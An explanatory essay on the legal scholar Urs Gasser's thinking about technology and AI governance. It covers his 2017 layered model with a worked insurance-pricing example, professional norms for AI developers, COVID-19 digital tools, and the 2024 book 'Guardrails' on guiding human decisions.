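# Urs Gasser on AI governance: the layered model, Guardrails and rules that work across borders

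## From internet law to artificial intelligence: Gasser's work up to 2017

Urs Gasser is a Swiss legal scholar who studies how societies steer new technologies. He began with the internet, moved on to cloud computing and digital privacy, and in 2017 turned to artificial intelligence (AI). Much of his work on AI is based on ideas he developed for the earlier technologies: that law is one of several ways to steer technology, that it can help a new technology develop as well as restrict it, and that different countries' rules can work together without being the same.

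### Career

Gasser has a doctorate from the University of St. Gallen and a master's degree in law from Harvard, according to Stanford Law School, where he is a fellow in quantum technology. He directed the Research Center for Information Law at St. Gallen. *What is Information Law* (Gasser, 2002), one of his first essays there, starts from the field's origins in rules about particular technologies and widens the field to cover a society's whole order of information and knowledge.

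His connection with Harvard's internet research centre, now the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, also goes back to 2002, when he was a teaching assistant to John Palfrey, later his co-author on several books. He was the centre's executive director from 2009 to 2021. The centre's notice of his departure, *Urs Gasser to embark on new role across the Atlantic*, lists a worldwide network of more than a hundred internet research centres among the results of those years.

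He then moved to the Technical University of Munich (TUM) as professor of public policy, governance and innovative technology. In July 2026 TUM's profile page, *Prof. Dr. Urs Gasser*, listed him as dean of its School of Social Sciences and Technology and rector of the Hochschule für Politik, its school of politics and public policy. TUM's *Results of the 2025 university elections* records his re-election as dean. He also sits on Berkman Klein's board and chairs Thailand's international advisory panel on AI governance. Earlier, he advised the German chancellor Angela Merkel as a member of her Digital Council.

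### Governance, hard law and soft law

Regulation in the narrow sense means a state making and enforcing rules. Governance also includes everyone else who steers behaviour. *Cloud Innovation and the Law* (Gasser, 2013) illustrates the difference with cloud computing, the renting of storage and processing power in distant data centres. Many national and supranational public bodies issue overlapping norms for the cloud. Markets, social norms and technical design also control behaviour, as do standards bodies and trade associations. Governments are among those controlled, because they are cloud customers too.

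Hard law is binding legislation and regulation, while soft law covers guidelines, standards and codes of practice that are not enforceable in themselves. In the cloud case, a proposed European privacy regulation would become hard law if adopted, while American officials' guidelines for buying cloud services were soft law. Many arrangements fall in between, such as what Gasser calls co-regulation, in which government and industry write a security standard together. He found that governments chose among these methods issue by issue, without a general plan. The European Union favoured direct intervention on privacy but was willing to consider softer methods for contract terms.

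Soft methods have a known weakness, which matters more when the technology is hard to understand. *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, from the Toronto-based Schwartz Reisman Institute, warns that officials who lack technical skill come to depend on the companies they oversee and may leave the decisions to them. Companies can also seek out the most lenient regulator. Gasser's broad notion of governance does not solve this problem by itself. It describes who takes part in governing, but a long list of participants can hide the fact that one of them has most of the power.

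In *Recoding Privacy Law*, Gasser (2016) described a shift from law centred on the state to governance through networks. He thought this shift was permanent and wanted privacy law rebuilt to fit it.

### How law responds to a new technology

Gasser rejects the common view that law chases technology and fails to catch up. In the cloud paper he points out that contract, copyright, competition and privacy law predated the cloud and shaped what companies could build. New technology, in turn, changes the tools that regulators use.

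Gasser's account of how law responds to new technology goes back to *Regulating Technological Innovation* (Gasser and Burkert 2007), an essay he wrote with Herbert Burkert, a colleague at St. Gallen. Burkert had already studied the European internet directives of 1995 to 2001 and concluded that legislators hesitate before a new technology, but that further rules follow once the first are made. Gasser later took from the essay a distinction between two basic responses: applying the old rules, which he calls subsumption, and making new law.

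Subsumption is the default, and it is less mechanical than it sounds. One of Gasser's examples is the American cable company Cablevision, which offered customers a video recorder that stored recordings on the company's own servers. Film and television companies sued for copyright infringement. A trial court ruled against Cablevision in 2007 and an appeals court ruled for it in 2008, both under the same long-standing statute. Subsumption also includes the use of contracts. Cloud providers and their customers wrote terms on data security and breach notices into their agreements before legislators had dealt with the subject.

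By the end of 2017 two responses had become three. The slides of a talk, Gasser (2017), in *Re-coding Privacy Law*, put gradual change over time between subsumption and innovation, with innovation meaning new statutes or new court doctrines. The fullest version came later, in a chapter he wrote while still at Harvard. Gasser, in *Futuring Digital Privacy*, describes the three this way:

- **Subsumption.** American courts judge complaints about Google and Facebook by privacy torts (civil wrongs) whose categories date from the late nineteenth century.
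- **Gradual innovation.** Courts set new precedents, or legislators adjust and add to existing norms, for instance by widening consumers' right to see the data a company holds on them. The core of the system stays as it was.
- **Deeper reform.** Lawmakers replace the approach itself. They might treat leaked and misused data as a kind of pollution, or offer companies legal immunity in return for accepting duties of loyalty to the people whose data they hold.

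The boundaries between the groups changed between the two versions. On the 2017 slides, any new statute counts as innovation; in the chapter, a new statute that keeps the old approach is only gradual. This is an improvement, since a long new law can change very little, but it makes the classification a matter of judgement. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, kept the main principles of the older European law and added a duty to build data protection into the design of systems, so one could defend putting it in either of the last two groups.

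Gasser leans towards deeper reform, at least for privacy, where he calls it "arguably, the most promising" route. But there is also a good case for patience, some of it in his own material. General doctrines of contract, tort and fraud apply to new technologies, while a statute about one technology becomes outdated as its definitions do. In 2012 a bill in the US Congress used the government standards agency's definition of cloud computing to create a new computer offence. The agency had never meant its definition for use in legislation, and legal scholars criticised the bill as imprecise.

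In the cloud paper, Gasser acknowledges how little lawmakers know at this stage. They have more anecdotes than data about the harm, rarely know in advance how a legal tool will perform, and often cannot say afterwards what success would have looked like. Gasser concludes that rules for a young technology need built-in mechanisms for learning, such as expiry dates and periodic reviews. He adds that the existing mechanisms are crude and that the European Union's review cycles are too long for the markets they are supposed to track.

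### What norms do: constrain, enable, level

The responses describe how law changes. Gasser has a separate scheme for what legal norms do once they are in force, which started as a reply to the common assumption that law acts as a constraint. Lawrence Lessig, the American scholar whose book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* shaped early internet law, described both law and software as constraints. In his account, law directs behaviour and threatens punishment afterwards, while software can block an act before it happens.

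In the blog post *How Can Law Foster Innovative Entrepreneurship?*, Gasser (2008) argued that law can hinder innovation, foster it or make no difference to it. He credited Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, his later co-author on "Guardrails", with showing that law helps entrepreneurs by acting as a leveller, protector and enforcer. In *Entrepreneurial Law*, Mayer-Schönberger (2007) went further than Gasser and wanted lawmakers to deliberately create tensions in the market for entrepreneurs to exploit.

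By the 2013 cloud paper, the scheme had settled into three functions. Constraining norms limit what people may do. In the United States, for example, anyone who wilfully distributes a copyrighted film online without permission risks statutory damages. Enabling norms create room for action. Contract law, for instance, lets a cloud provider and its customer set their own rules and rely on a court to enforce them. Levelling norms reduce imbalances of power or information. Competition law is the standard example, and Gasser cites the antitrust investigations of Google in Europe and the United States.

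A single law usually has several of these effects on different people or firms. Copyright constrains the person who shares a film and gives the studio a reason to make it. Government support for open technical standards enables a market and also weakens firms that own a closed standard. Since statutes don't fit into single categories, the scheme is better used to ask whom a proposed rule stops, whom it helps, and whether it narrows or widens the gap between them.

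Gasser has kept to this view of law. The textbook *Advanced Introduction to Law and Digital Technologies* (Gasser and Palfrey, 2025) covers AI, blockchain and quantum computing, with chapters on rights, processes, institutions and methods. Its main claim is that digital innovation has to develop in step with the law, which continues the earlier argument against the idea that law always lags behind technology.

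### Interoperability, from machines to laws

Engineers call two systems interoperable when they can exchange information and use what they receive. Palfrey and Gasser began studying interoperability in 2005 and published "Interop: The Promise and Perils of Highly Interconnected Systems" in June 2012, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile page, *Urs Gasser*.

In the book, Palfrey and Gasser add people and institutions to the engineers' idea. They distinguish four layers. The technological layer is the physical and software connection, and the data layer is a format that both sides can read. The human layer is people's ability and willingness to work together, and the institutional layer includes the organisations and laws around them. A failure at any layer breaks the exchange. Two hospitals with matching software and file formats will still not share a patient's record if their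 doctors use different terms for the same illness, or if privacy law forbids the transfer.

The benefits are mostly economic. Customers can switch suppliers and newcomers can build on what exists, which helps competition and innovation. The cloud market of the time lacked these benefits. Providers had reasons to make their services hard to leave, few standards existed for moving data elsewhere, and fear of being locked in reportedly kept many companies from using the cloud at all.

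Connecting systems also creates risks, because each new link gives attackers another way in, opens another route for personal data and lets faults spread further. Gasser's cloud paper mentions a single provider's failure in 2013 that reportedly affected more than 700,000 websites. A standard that everyone has adopted can also be very hard to replace with a better one. Palfrey and Gasser therefore look for the right degree of interoperability in each case, rather than the most possible, and for the mildest means of reaching it. That may be a company publishing its technical interfaces, an industry agreeing on a standard or, sometimes, a government requiring one. This is sensible advice, but the hard part is knowing when the right degree has been reached, and the book gives regulators no measure for this.

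Legal interoperability applies the same reasoning to law. At one extreme, every country has its own rules, and a company working in thirty countries must learn thirty systems. At the other, all countries share one text, and none can adapt it to its own values or try something different. Palfrey and Gasser look for a middle ground in which legal systems differ but fit together well enough for data, goods and services to cross borders. A 2011 European proposal, for example, would have created a common sales law that buyers and sellers in different countries could choose in place of national contract law, which would have stayed in force. The European Commission later dropped the proposal, so even an optional link between legal systems can fail for political reasons.

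In the privacy chapter Gasser applied the idea a third time, to the fit between law and technology. Technology can help protect privacy as well as threaten it. Computer scientists can estimate the risk that someone will identify a person in a supposedly anonymous dataset, and lawmakers can then decide what level of risk is unacceptable. Differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits what published statistics can reveal about any one person, gives lawmakers an exact measure to refer to, and the US Census has adopted it.

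### Artificial intelligence in 2017

In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta announced a $27 million fund for research on AI in the public interest. It paid for the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, anchored by the MIT Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center, which Gasser led as executive director. The aim was to bring social scientists, lawyers and philosophers into a field dominated by engineers and companies.

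Berkman Klein's projects dealt with autonomous vehicles, AI's influence on the news and information people see, and the risk that AI would widen inequality between and within countries. One lasting product of the fellowship programme that the two institutions ran together was the Data Nutrition Label, a short standard summary of what a dataset contains and lacks, modelled on food labels.

Gasser set out his first thoughts on the role of law in AI in June 2017, in a short essay called *AI and the Law* and subtitled "Setting the Stage". The essay puts killer robots aside in its first line and turns to the narrower systems then entering schools, homes and hospitals, with technology, telecommunications and financial firms among the early adopters. Gasser expected large gains in well-being, safety and productivity, though he called the evidence for them anecdotal. He also saw significant risks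 for workers, developers, firms and governments, and thought that society was "only beginning to understand" the ethical and legal problems or to develop suitable forms of governance. He had taken a similar position on cloud computing four years earlier, when he was also dealing with a young technology, thin evidence and a legal system that already had many rules in force. His distinction between narrow tools and superhuman machines was natural in 2017, but general-purpose models have since blurred it.

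Courts and officials also use AI to make legal decisions, which raises a problem that the cloud hardly did. Massachusetts was then considering actuarial risk assessment for its criminal justice system, using statistical tools that estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to commit another offence. Researchers at Harvard and MIT sent the state's legislature open letters about this in November 2017 and February 2018, and the Berkman Klein Center lists both among Gasser's publications. When a court relies on such an estimate, the legal system is using the technology as well as responding to it. A defendant who wants to contest the decision has to contest the software too, and will usually know far less about it than the company that built it.

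That gap in knowledge is a reason for levelling norms, and it was the starting point for the layered model of AI governance that Gasser and the Brazilian computer scientist Virgilio Almeida proposed in November 2017. They called AI systems "black boxes" that leave consumers and policymakers with far less information than developers have.

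## The three-layer model of 2017 and its applications to 2021

In *A Layered Model for AI Governance*, Gasser and Almeida (2017) derived their scheme from three problems, one of which was the information gap. The five-page article appeared in IEEE Internet Computing, a magazine for engineers. Policy debate at the time mostly produced lists of issues, such as bias, autonomous weapons, safety, privacy and lost jobs. Gasser and Almeida reproduced one such list and then asked why everything on it is hard to govern.

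### Three problems and three layers

Because of the information gap, Gasser and Almeida want governance to spread knowledge about AI as well as set limits.

People also disagree about what they want from AI. Gasser and Almeida thought the debate focused on AI's harms and neglected its benefits. They wanted a place where different groups could weigh both, and a way for countries with different values to connect their rules, as in "Interop".

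The last problem, which they call "government mismatches", would remain even if everyone understood the technology and agreed on its aims. A state would still have to find effective and legitimate ways to steer something complex and unpredictable.

Gasser and Almeida conclude that a state issuing commands cannot govern AI alone. They look to newer approaches such as polycentric governance, in which many overlapping decision-makers share the work and none has final authority over all the others. Many of these approaches are modular, and Gasser and Almeida base their own model on this modularity.

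Engineers use modularity to manage complex systems. They group tasks that depend heavily on one another, so that they have fewer connections to analyse. Layering is one form of modularity. The standard example is the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model of the late 1970s, which divides the work of a computer network into seven layers, from the physical cable up to the application. Each layer provides a defined service to the one above, so a company can replace copper wire with optical fibre without anyone rewriting an email program.

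Gasser and Almeida place three layers between AI applications and society. The technical layer, at the bottom, consists of algorithms and data. Its instruments include five principles for accountable algorithms: responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. The principles came out of a computer science seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, whose participants also suggested that developers write a social impact statement. The layer also includes rules for handling data, including safeguards against discrimination.

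The ethical layer contains principles that apply to every kind of AI system. Gasser and Almeida name human rights and the general principles of the IEEE, the engineers' association, as sources.

The social and legal layer, at the top, creates institutions and gives them responsibilities. The example is legal scholar Matthew Scherer's proposal for a public body that would define AI, certify systems and exempt some research from strict liability (liability without proof of fault).

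As an example of regional law, Gasser and Almeida cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and what they call its limited "right to explanation" of automated decisions. According to the title of the work they cite for this, however, no such right exists. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice moved closer to Gasser and Almeida's view. In a case about an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

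The layers can develop at different speeds. In the near term, Gasser and Almeida would concentrate on standards and principles for algorithms. Countries would pass specific legislation later, once the applications had matured, and some layers would apply only where the risks were "substantial and concrete". Without an international law on AI, a global committee drawn from different sectors could act as "curator" of principles and emerging norms. Gasser and Almeida give this proposal one sentence and do not specify the committee's powers, membership or funding.

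### An insurance price in three layers

The article's main example of an ethical breach, also given in a single sentence, is an AI application that analyses an insurer's data and charges a group of people more because of variables such as gender or age. This violates the principle of equal or fair treatment. Gasser and Almeida leave the example in the ethical layer, but it also has a technical and a legal side.

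Suppose a motor insurer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female customers, all over 25. (The prices and customer numbers are invented.) The pricing system charges everyone €500 a year, plus €200 for a powerful engine and €60 for being a man. Half of the men and a fifth of the women have powerful engines.

At the technical layer, an auditor takes a customer's file, changes only the sex and runs the calculation again. The price changes by €60, which shows that the system uses sex directly. The insurer then drops the surcharge and raises the basic price by €30 to bring in the same total.

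| | With the surcharge for men | Without it, basic price €530 |
|---|---|---|
| Average man pays | €660 | €630 |
| Average woman pays | €540 | €570 |
| Gap between the averages | €120 | €60 |
| Gap between a man and a woman with the same engine | €60 | €0 |

The audit explains the price but cannot settle whether it is fair. People with the same engine now pay the same, which is one common measure of fairness. Another measure is the gap between the averages, and men still pay €60 more on average.

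At the ethical layer, equal treatment counts against the surcharge. Insurers have long replied that fairness means paying for the risk you bring. If men with the same engine do cost €60 more in claims, the new price makes women pay part of that difference. Gasser and Almeida do not discuss this reply, and their phrase "equal or fair treatment" could cover either view.

EU law now bars insurers from using sex to set individual premiums. A 2004 directive introduced the ban but let member states permit proportionate differences where accurate statistics showed sex to be a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the Belgian law that relied on this exception. On 1 March 2011 the Court of Justice struck down the exception with effect from 21 December 2012. It reasoned narrowly that the directive was meant to achieve premiums that do not depend on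 sex, and that an exception without an end date could defeat that aim permanently.

The €60 surcharge would therefore be unlawful in a new contract, no matter how good the insurer's statistics are. The €60 gap that remains after the correction is probably lawful. European Commission guidelines of December 2011 let insurers keep pricing by engine size, even if more men drive powerful cars, provided that engine size is a risk factor in its own right.

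If the insurer also charged drivers under 25 an extra €300, it would break the same ethical principle by Gasser and Almeida's account, but no EU directive forbids this, though national law can be stricter. The EU's 2000 directive against age discrimination covers only employment. In 2008 the Commission proposed another directive for goods and services, but it was blocked for years in the Council, where it needs unanimity. Even that proposal would have let member states allow age-based premiums backed by statistics.

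The layered model does not settle whether the insurer should drop the €300 surcharge. Gasser and Almeida write that ethical and technical principles can be a starting point for legal norms, alongside existing law and human rights. On that reading, the ethical objection is a reason to change the law, and the surcharge stays until then. Human rights do not settle the question either, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination by sex and by age in the same sentence. A decent argument for treating the two differently, though one from outside the model, is that most people are young drivers for a while, whereas a price based on sex affects the same people all their lives.

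### Where the comparison with networks fails

Network layers work because engineers have specified what each one passes to the next. Gasser and Almeida specify nothing similar for their layers, such as what an audit must deliver to an ethics board or what the board must deliver to a legislator. The layers' contents also overlap. Fairness is in the technical layer, equal treatment is in the ethical layer, and human rights are in both the ethical and legal layers. A legislator who redefines discrimination therefore also changes what the auditor has to measure, which is the kind of dependence modularity is supposed to reduce.

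The model sorts instruments but does not settle conflicts between them. Gasser and Almeida claim little more for it, calling it "a helpful heuristic" for showing how principles, policies, norms and laws can work together. It is useful in that role. A ministry could use it to notice that it has published ethical principles but has no means of auditing anything, or that it has drafted a law whose terms no engineer can test.

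The proposed timing is harder to defend. In the insurance case, binding law came first, and any new pricing software had to fit it. Early standards can also be hard to replace, as Palfrey and Gasser warned in "Interop", and the firms that know the most are likely to influence them most. But a detailed AI statute passed in 2017 would have been written for narrow tools and might fit today's general-purpose models badly.

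Sabbah and Uziel (2026) propose a different three-layer model in *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, an article for the website Lawfare. They adapt an account of the internet that the legal scholar Yochai Benkler gave in 2000. Their infrastructure layer contains chips, data centres and, on a wider view, energy. The logical layer contains models, software and protocols, and the social layer contains applications and the people and institutions using them. They mention Gasser's model in one sentence, as a valuable scheme with an ethical layer, but prefer their own because they consider it simpler and closer to how AI companies see their work.

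Sabbah and Uziel's layers are parts of the technology, whereas Gasser and Almeida's are kinds of rules. This makes it easier to assign a law or an institution to a layer in the newer scheme. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, for instance, belongs mainly to the logical layer because it applies to the developers of the most advanced models. But the newer scheme is no better at separating the layers from one another. Sabbah and Uziel concede that training data and AI agents cut across them, and that a rule about fair outcomes in the social layer may force developers to change the data in the logical layer.

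Gasser's later description of AI governance is less tidy than his model. In *Governing AI With Intelligence*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he writes of a "complex and thickening canopy" of principles, norms, processes and institutions.

### Professional norms

Principles have little effect unless someone applies them in daily work, and the people best placed to do so are those who build the systems. Gasser and Carolyn Schmitt examined the role of professional norms in a chapter for the Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI, which they summarized in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Role of Professional Norms in AI Governance* (2019). They write that these norms can play only a limited part and are "certainly not sufficient". But norms can also develop from the bottom up, and they see in them a "reservoir of contextual norms" that could help hold people to account. A team working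 on medical scans, for example, will meet problems that a general principle of fairness does not cover.

People who work on AI don't belong to a single profession. An actuary, a data scientist and a software engineer might all work on the insurer's price. In many countries the actuary has passed a professional body's examinations and is subject to its discipline. The other two may belong to the IEEE or the Association for Computing Machinery, which both have codes of ethics, but they don't have to join, and they can keep doing the same job if they are expelled.

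*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of 21 major guidelines, similarly argues that misconduct may damage someone's reputation or restrict their membership of a professional body, but has few other consequences. It also argues that this weak enforcement is part of the guidelines' appeal to companies, which can point to their ethical commitments when legislators consider binding rules. If so, professional norms could delay the accountability that Gasser and Schmitt hope they will support.

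People who expect more from professional codes usually point to medicine. Doctors share the aim of serving the patient's health and owe the patient duties. They also have a long professional tradition, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and licensing boards and courts that can punish them. AI developers have much less of this. The insurer's data scientist works for the insurer and owes the driver no comparable duty. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the political philosopher Rob Reich considers the AI community badly behind in developing robust professional norms.

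Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, proposes closing the gap by turning AI engineers into a regulated profession, with liability for malpractice and a duty to third parties. Engineers could defend themselves by showing that they had followed the profession's customary standard of care, which should also strengthen their position against employers who want to cut corners.

In the Fordham University interview *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*, Sharma discusses objections to her licensing proposal. Critics fear that licensing would chill innovation, and that boards made up of practitioners would keep competitors out and fail to discipline their own members. Sharma rejects another objection, that AI development has no standards to enforce. Her proposal would turn soft law into hard law, so it supports Gasser and Schmitt's view that professional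 norms are not enough by themselves.

### Digital tools against COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, governments had to decide within weeks whether to use phone data against the pandemic. *Digital tools against COVID-19* (Gasser, Ienca and colleagues, 2020), published in The Lancet Digital Health, was a guide for them. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Digital tools against COVID-19* (2020), the guide combined knowledge of health policy, ethics and technology governance with practical experience. Many of the tools did not depend on AI, but Gasser again faced a new technology with little evidence on how well it worked.

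The paper sorts the tools by purpose:

- Proximity and contact tracing. Singapore's TraceTogether app logged nearby phones by Bluetooth and alerted people who had been close to an infected user.
- Symptom monitoring. Users of Spain's CoronaMadrid app reported their symptoms, which also helped the government follow the disease.
- Quarantine control. Taiwan's Electronic Fence tracked the phones of people in quarantine after arriving from abroad.
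- Flow modelling. Aggregated, anonymised location data showed how populations moved and whether distancing rules were working.

For each type of tool, Gasser and colleagues recorded who was involved, how sensitive the data were, where they came from and what kind of consent people gave. They were responding to a public debate that set saving lives against privacy and treated all the tools as alike. A Bluetooth log of nearby phones generally reveals less than an app that enforces quarantine, and totals from phone masts reveal less than one person's GPS trail. Compulsory quarantine apps were the hardest case, because a voluntary app might not work.

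The ethical principles come from public health ethics and data ethics. A tool has to be scientifically valid and clearly benefit the public, and any intrusion has to be proportionate, which for Gasser and colleagues means that it must help restore the other freedoms that lockdowns suspended. They also examine consent, discrimination, unequal access, the reuse of data for other purposes and the risk that emergency powers outlast the emergency.

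In the ten steps for decision-makers, officials first settle their values and red lines, then define a specific objective, and only then compare tools, so that they don't get locked into one. They assess the risks even under time pressure, plan for the whole life of the data and build privacy into the design. They assemble a team from several disciplines, keep the public informed, set up independent oversight with rules for when to stop, and record what they learn.

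These steps are easier to use than the three layers because they have a definite user and a rough order. They also put purpose before technical design, whereas the 2017 timetable began with standards and principles for algorithms. Some of the advice is strict. Officials should work within established law rather than resort to emergency measures, and using digital tools without large-scale testing, universal health care and adequate social safety nets is "misguided and irresponsible". The paper is less definite on how much benefit justifies how much intrusion. It mentions a test of "reasonable benefit" but adds that what is reasonable depends on the other risks.

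Singapore soon provided an example of the risk of reuse. In January 2021 its government acknowledged that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations, although it had earlier assured the public that the data were for contact tracing only. TraceTogether belonged to one of the less intrusive types, but its Bluetooth design did not prevent this use. Parliament then passed legislation restricting police use to seven categories of serious crime.

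### Who is left out

A tool that runs on a smartphone excludes everyone who does not have one. Gasser and colleagues report that two-thirds of the world's population had no smartphone in 2019. In India, 24% of adults said they owned one, and in Japan, Italy and Canada most people over 50 did not. They warn that such tools could widen health inequalities without other measures.

Exclusion was already the subject of the Global Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion, held in Rio de Janeiro in November 2017, the month the layered model appeared. Its organisers included the Berkman Klein Center and Brazil's Institute for Technology and Society. It focused on people whom AI might harm or leave out, including poor communities, women, young people, ethnic minorities and people with disabilities. Even when people in these groups own a device, the training data may not represent them and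 they may have no say in the design. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ethics and Governance of AI* describes a related aim, narrowing the knowledge gap between AI "experts" and the people who use the systems or feel their effects, which is the layered model's first problem seen from the user's side.

Gasser had studied young people's use of the internet for years when he published *Youth and Artificial Intelligence: Where We Stand* in 2019 with Alexa Hasse, Sandra Cortesi and Andres Lombana-Bermudez. The paper focuses on 12- to 18-year-olds and covers education, health and well-being, and the future of work. They present early lessons and open questions more than firm findings, and ask policymakers, teachers and parents to help young people use AI in ways that are ethical and good for them.

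Most teenagers cannot vote, and parents or schools often choose the systems they use. The 2017 article called for governments, civil society, companies and academia to be "at the table". Teenagers are not included as a separate group, so they depend on one of those four to represent them.

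## "Guardrails" (2024): how society should guide human decisions

The layered model sorted rules for AI systems. Gasser turned to the people who use such systems in "Guardrails: Guiding Human Decisions in the Age of AI" (Princeton University Press, March 2024), which he wrote with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, professor of internet governance and regulation at Oxford. They argue that societies should focus on governing human decisions, and that technology should not take over wherever people decide badly.

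According to *Guardrails*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of the book's launch at Harvard, internet regulators first worried about who controlled the network, and later about who controlled the data. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger consider the focus on data mistaken, or at least incomplete, because AI's real promise is better decisions. As people learn more about their own cognitive flaws, they become more tempted to let a machine decide.

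### Guardrails for people

A guardrail, in the book's sense, is a social influence that guides a person's decision without making it. Like the rail beside a road, it marks a limit that people can still cross. It can affect what information people have, how they choose among their options, or how firmly a choice binds them afterwards. For example, drug companies must disclose side effects by law, and researchers declare conflicts of interest by custom.

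The book is about influences on people, but in the AI industry a guardrail acts on an AI system, making it less likely to produce false or harmful output. Joanna Bryson, who reviewed the book for *Science*, had expected it to deal partly with guardrails of this kind. In a blog post also titled *Guardrails*, which includes paragraphs the journal cut from her review, she explains that they give a language model extra context to nudge it towards acceptable answers, without any guarantee of success. She sees a likeness between the two kinds of guardrail, since neither is an absolute barrier.

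*Guardrails* opens with the collision of two aircraft over the German town of Überlingen on 1 July 2002. An air traffic controller told a Russian airliner to descend, but the airliner's automatic warning system signalled it to climb. A freighter on a crossing course got an automatic signal to descend. The Russian crew obeyed the controller, and everyone on both aircraft died. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger reject obeying the machine as a general strategy, though the crash seems to support it. They think the kind of decision a guardrail makes possible matters more than whether the guardrail is technical or social.

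### Misinformation, bias and doubt

AI seems well suited to filtering out false information, because it could remove much of it before anyone saw it. Fuxreiter (2024), in *Book review*, cites MIT research that found people shared false information on Twitter 70% more often than accurate information.

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger object that filters handle context and changing social norms poorly, which is why Facebook also employed 15,000 human moderators. They also worry that people who leave the checking to technology could lose the ability to judge what is true and "shed resilience and the capacity to adapt", a phrase DeNoma quotes in *Guardrails*, a review for Shelf Awareness. This is plausible, but it depends on the kind of falsehood. Few people are worse off because a filter deletes fraudulent emails, and nobody has time to check everything in a news feed. The argument applies better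 to disputed political or scientific claims, where the filter's owner may be wrong.

The book's main example of bias is a Black couple who were refused a mortgage despite having six-figure salaries and very good credit scores. The mortgage company denied that race played a part, and the couple eventually got the loan. According to Berkey's (2024) review in *Family Medicine*, the book also cites wider evidence that lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. Software trained on biased human decisions will repeat the bias, and later software may learn from the earlier software's decisions and make it worse.

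The 80% figure comes from an investigation by the news organisation The Markup, which did not have the applicants' credit scores and so could not determine how much of the gap the software caused. Software has one advantage over a biased loan officer because an auditor can test it directly, as in the insurance example.

The third problem is deciding under doubt, when people lack important facts and may be unable to reverse the decision. AI learns from past data, so it works best when the future resembles the past. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger conclude that people facing an uncertain future need more options.

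AI may also make people less willing to admit doubt. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 314 people were asked six difficult questions about films. Those without AI declined to answer about 36% of the time, while those who could ask an AI tool almost never declined. The results were much the same in a second experiment, where all the AI's answers were wrong. The effect persisted when the researchers paid people for accuracy, though a film quiz is very different from a medical or financial decision.

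### Three principles

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger propose three principles for good guardrails, which Mayer-Schönberger explained in a 2024 talk hosted and summarised by Janus Boye. Guardrails should empower individuals by helping them decide better, instead of letting a machine or the community second-guess what is best for them. They should be anchored in society, meaning that they come out of public debate and that people apply and enforce them. They should also encourage learning, by the person who decides and by everyone else. Mayer-Schönberger added that learning requires transparency, because people can't learn from failures they never hear about.

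The chapter on the principles begins with Robert Falcon Scott's expedition to the South Pole. Roald Amundsen reached the Pole about a month before Scott and returned safely, while Scott and his companions died on the way back. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger blame the outcome on bad decisions shaped by social guardrails. Sledge hauling, as described in histories of the expedition, is a good example. British polar explorers admired men who pulled their own sledges, and Scott's party did so for much of the journey, whereas Amundsen relied on dogs.

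A norm can therefore have deep social roots, fit well with a group's other norms and still contribute to people's deaths. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger thus have good reason not to make consistency and coherence the main tests of a guardrail. But the example is also a problem for their second principle, social anchoring, because Scott's norms were about as socially anchored as norms can be. That principle seems to need the learning principle to correct it.

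After setting out the three principles, the chapter discusses the creation of ICANN, the organisation that manages the internet's domain names. In 1998 the US government asked the private sector to set up such a body. An open forum chaired by the law professor Tamar Frankel held meetings on several continents to seek consensus on its design. But the organisations already running the system negotiated much of the design among themselves, and the forum's planned final meeting never took place. The forum relied on an informal norm of consensus, and no formal rule bound the founders to the result. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger conclude that formal and informal guardrails can reinforce each other and should be linked.

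### A car that cannot break the speed limit

In his talk, Mayer-Schönberger rejected the idea of fitting cars with a chip that stops them from exceeding the speed limit. The chip takes the decision away from the driver, and he believes people should always be able to go against a guideline.

With such a chip, a driver taking an injured child to hospital could no longer weigh the risk of speeding against the emergency. Officials would lose information, since widespread speeding on one road can be a sign that the limit there is badly chosen. A court can also excuse a justified breach after hearing the reasons, which a chip can't do.

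But much of the danger of speeding falls on other people. A pedestrian killed by a speeding car loses far more agency than the chip would take from the driver, so the principle of empowering individuals does not clearly favour either side. Some overrides also leave the driver's agency intact. Anti-lock brakes, which Mayer-Schönberger also mentioned, control the wheels more finely than the driver's foot can, but they carry out the driver's decision to stop, whereas the chip overrules the driver's decision to speed.

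A hard limit is better when good reasons to exceed it are rare, a mistake could kill someone, and milder measures leave many dangerous decisions unchanged. EU law requires speed limiters on heavy lorries, generally set at 90 kilometres an hour. New cars need only a system that warns the driver or eases off the power, and the driver can override it. The car rule is close to what Mayer-Schönberger wants. The stricter lorry rule is also easy to defend, because a lorry does more damage in a crash and its driver seldom needs to go faster.

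### When errors cannot be undone

People can learn from their own mistakes only if they survive them. The book's answer is to keep decisions reversible where possible, through second chances and a wider range of options, and to let people learn from one another. Mayer-Schönberger's example of a reversible decision was the right to cancel a flight within 24 hours of booking and get a full refund. (Boye's summary calls this an EU rule, but it is an American one.)

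People who die in a plane crash can't learn from it, so only others can. Pilots must now obey the collision warning system immediately, even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. They could have had a clear rule before the Überlingen crash, because seventeen months earlier two Japan Airlines jets had almost collided after one crew followed a controller instead of the warning system. People can learn the same lesson from a near miss as from a crash, with much less harm, provided that someone acts on it.

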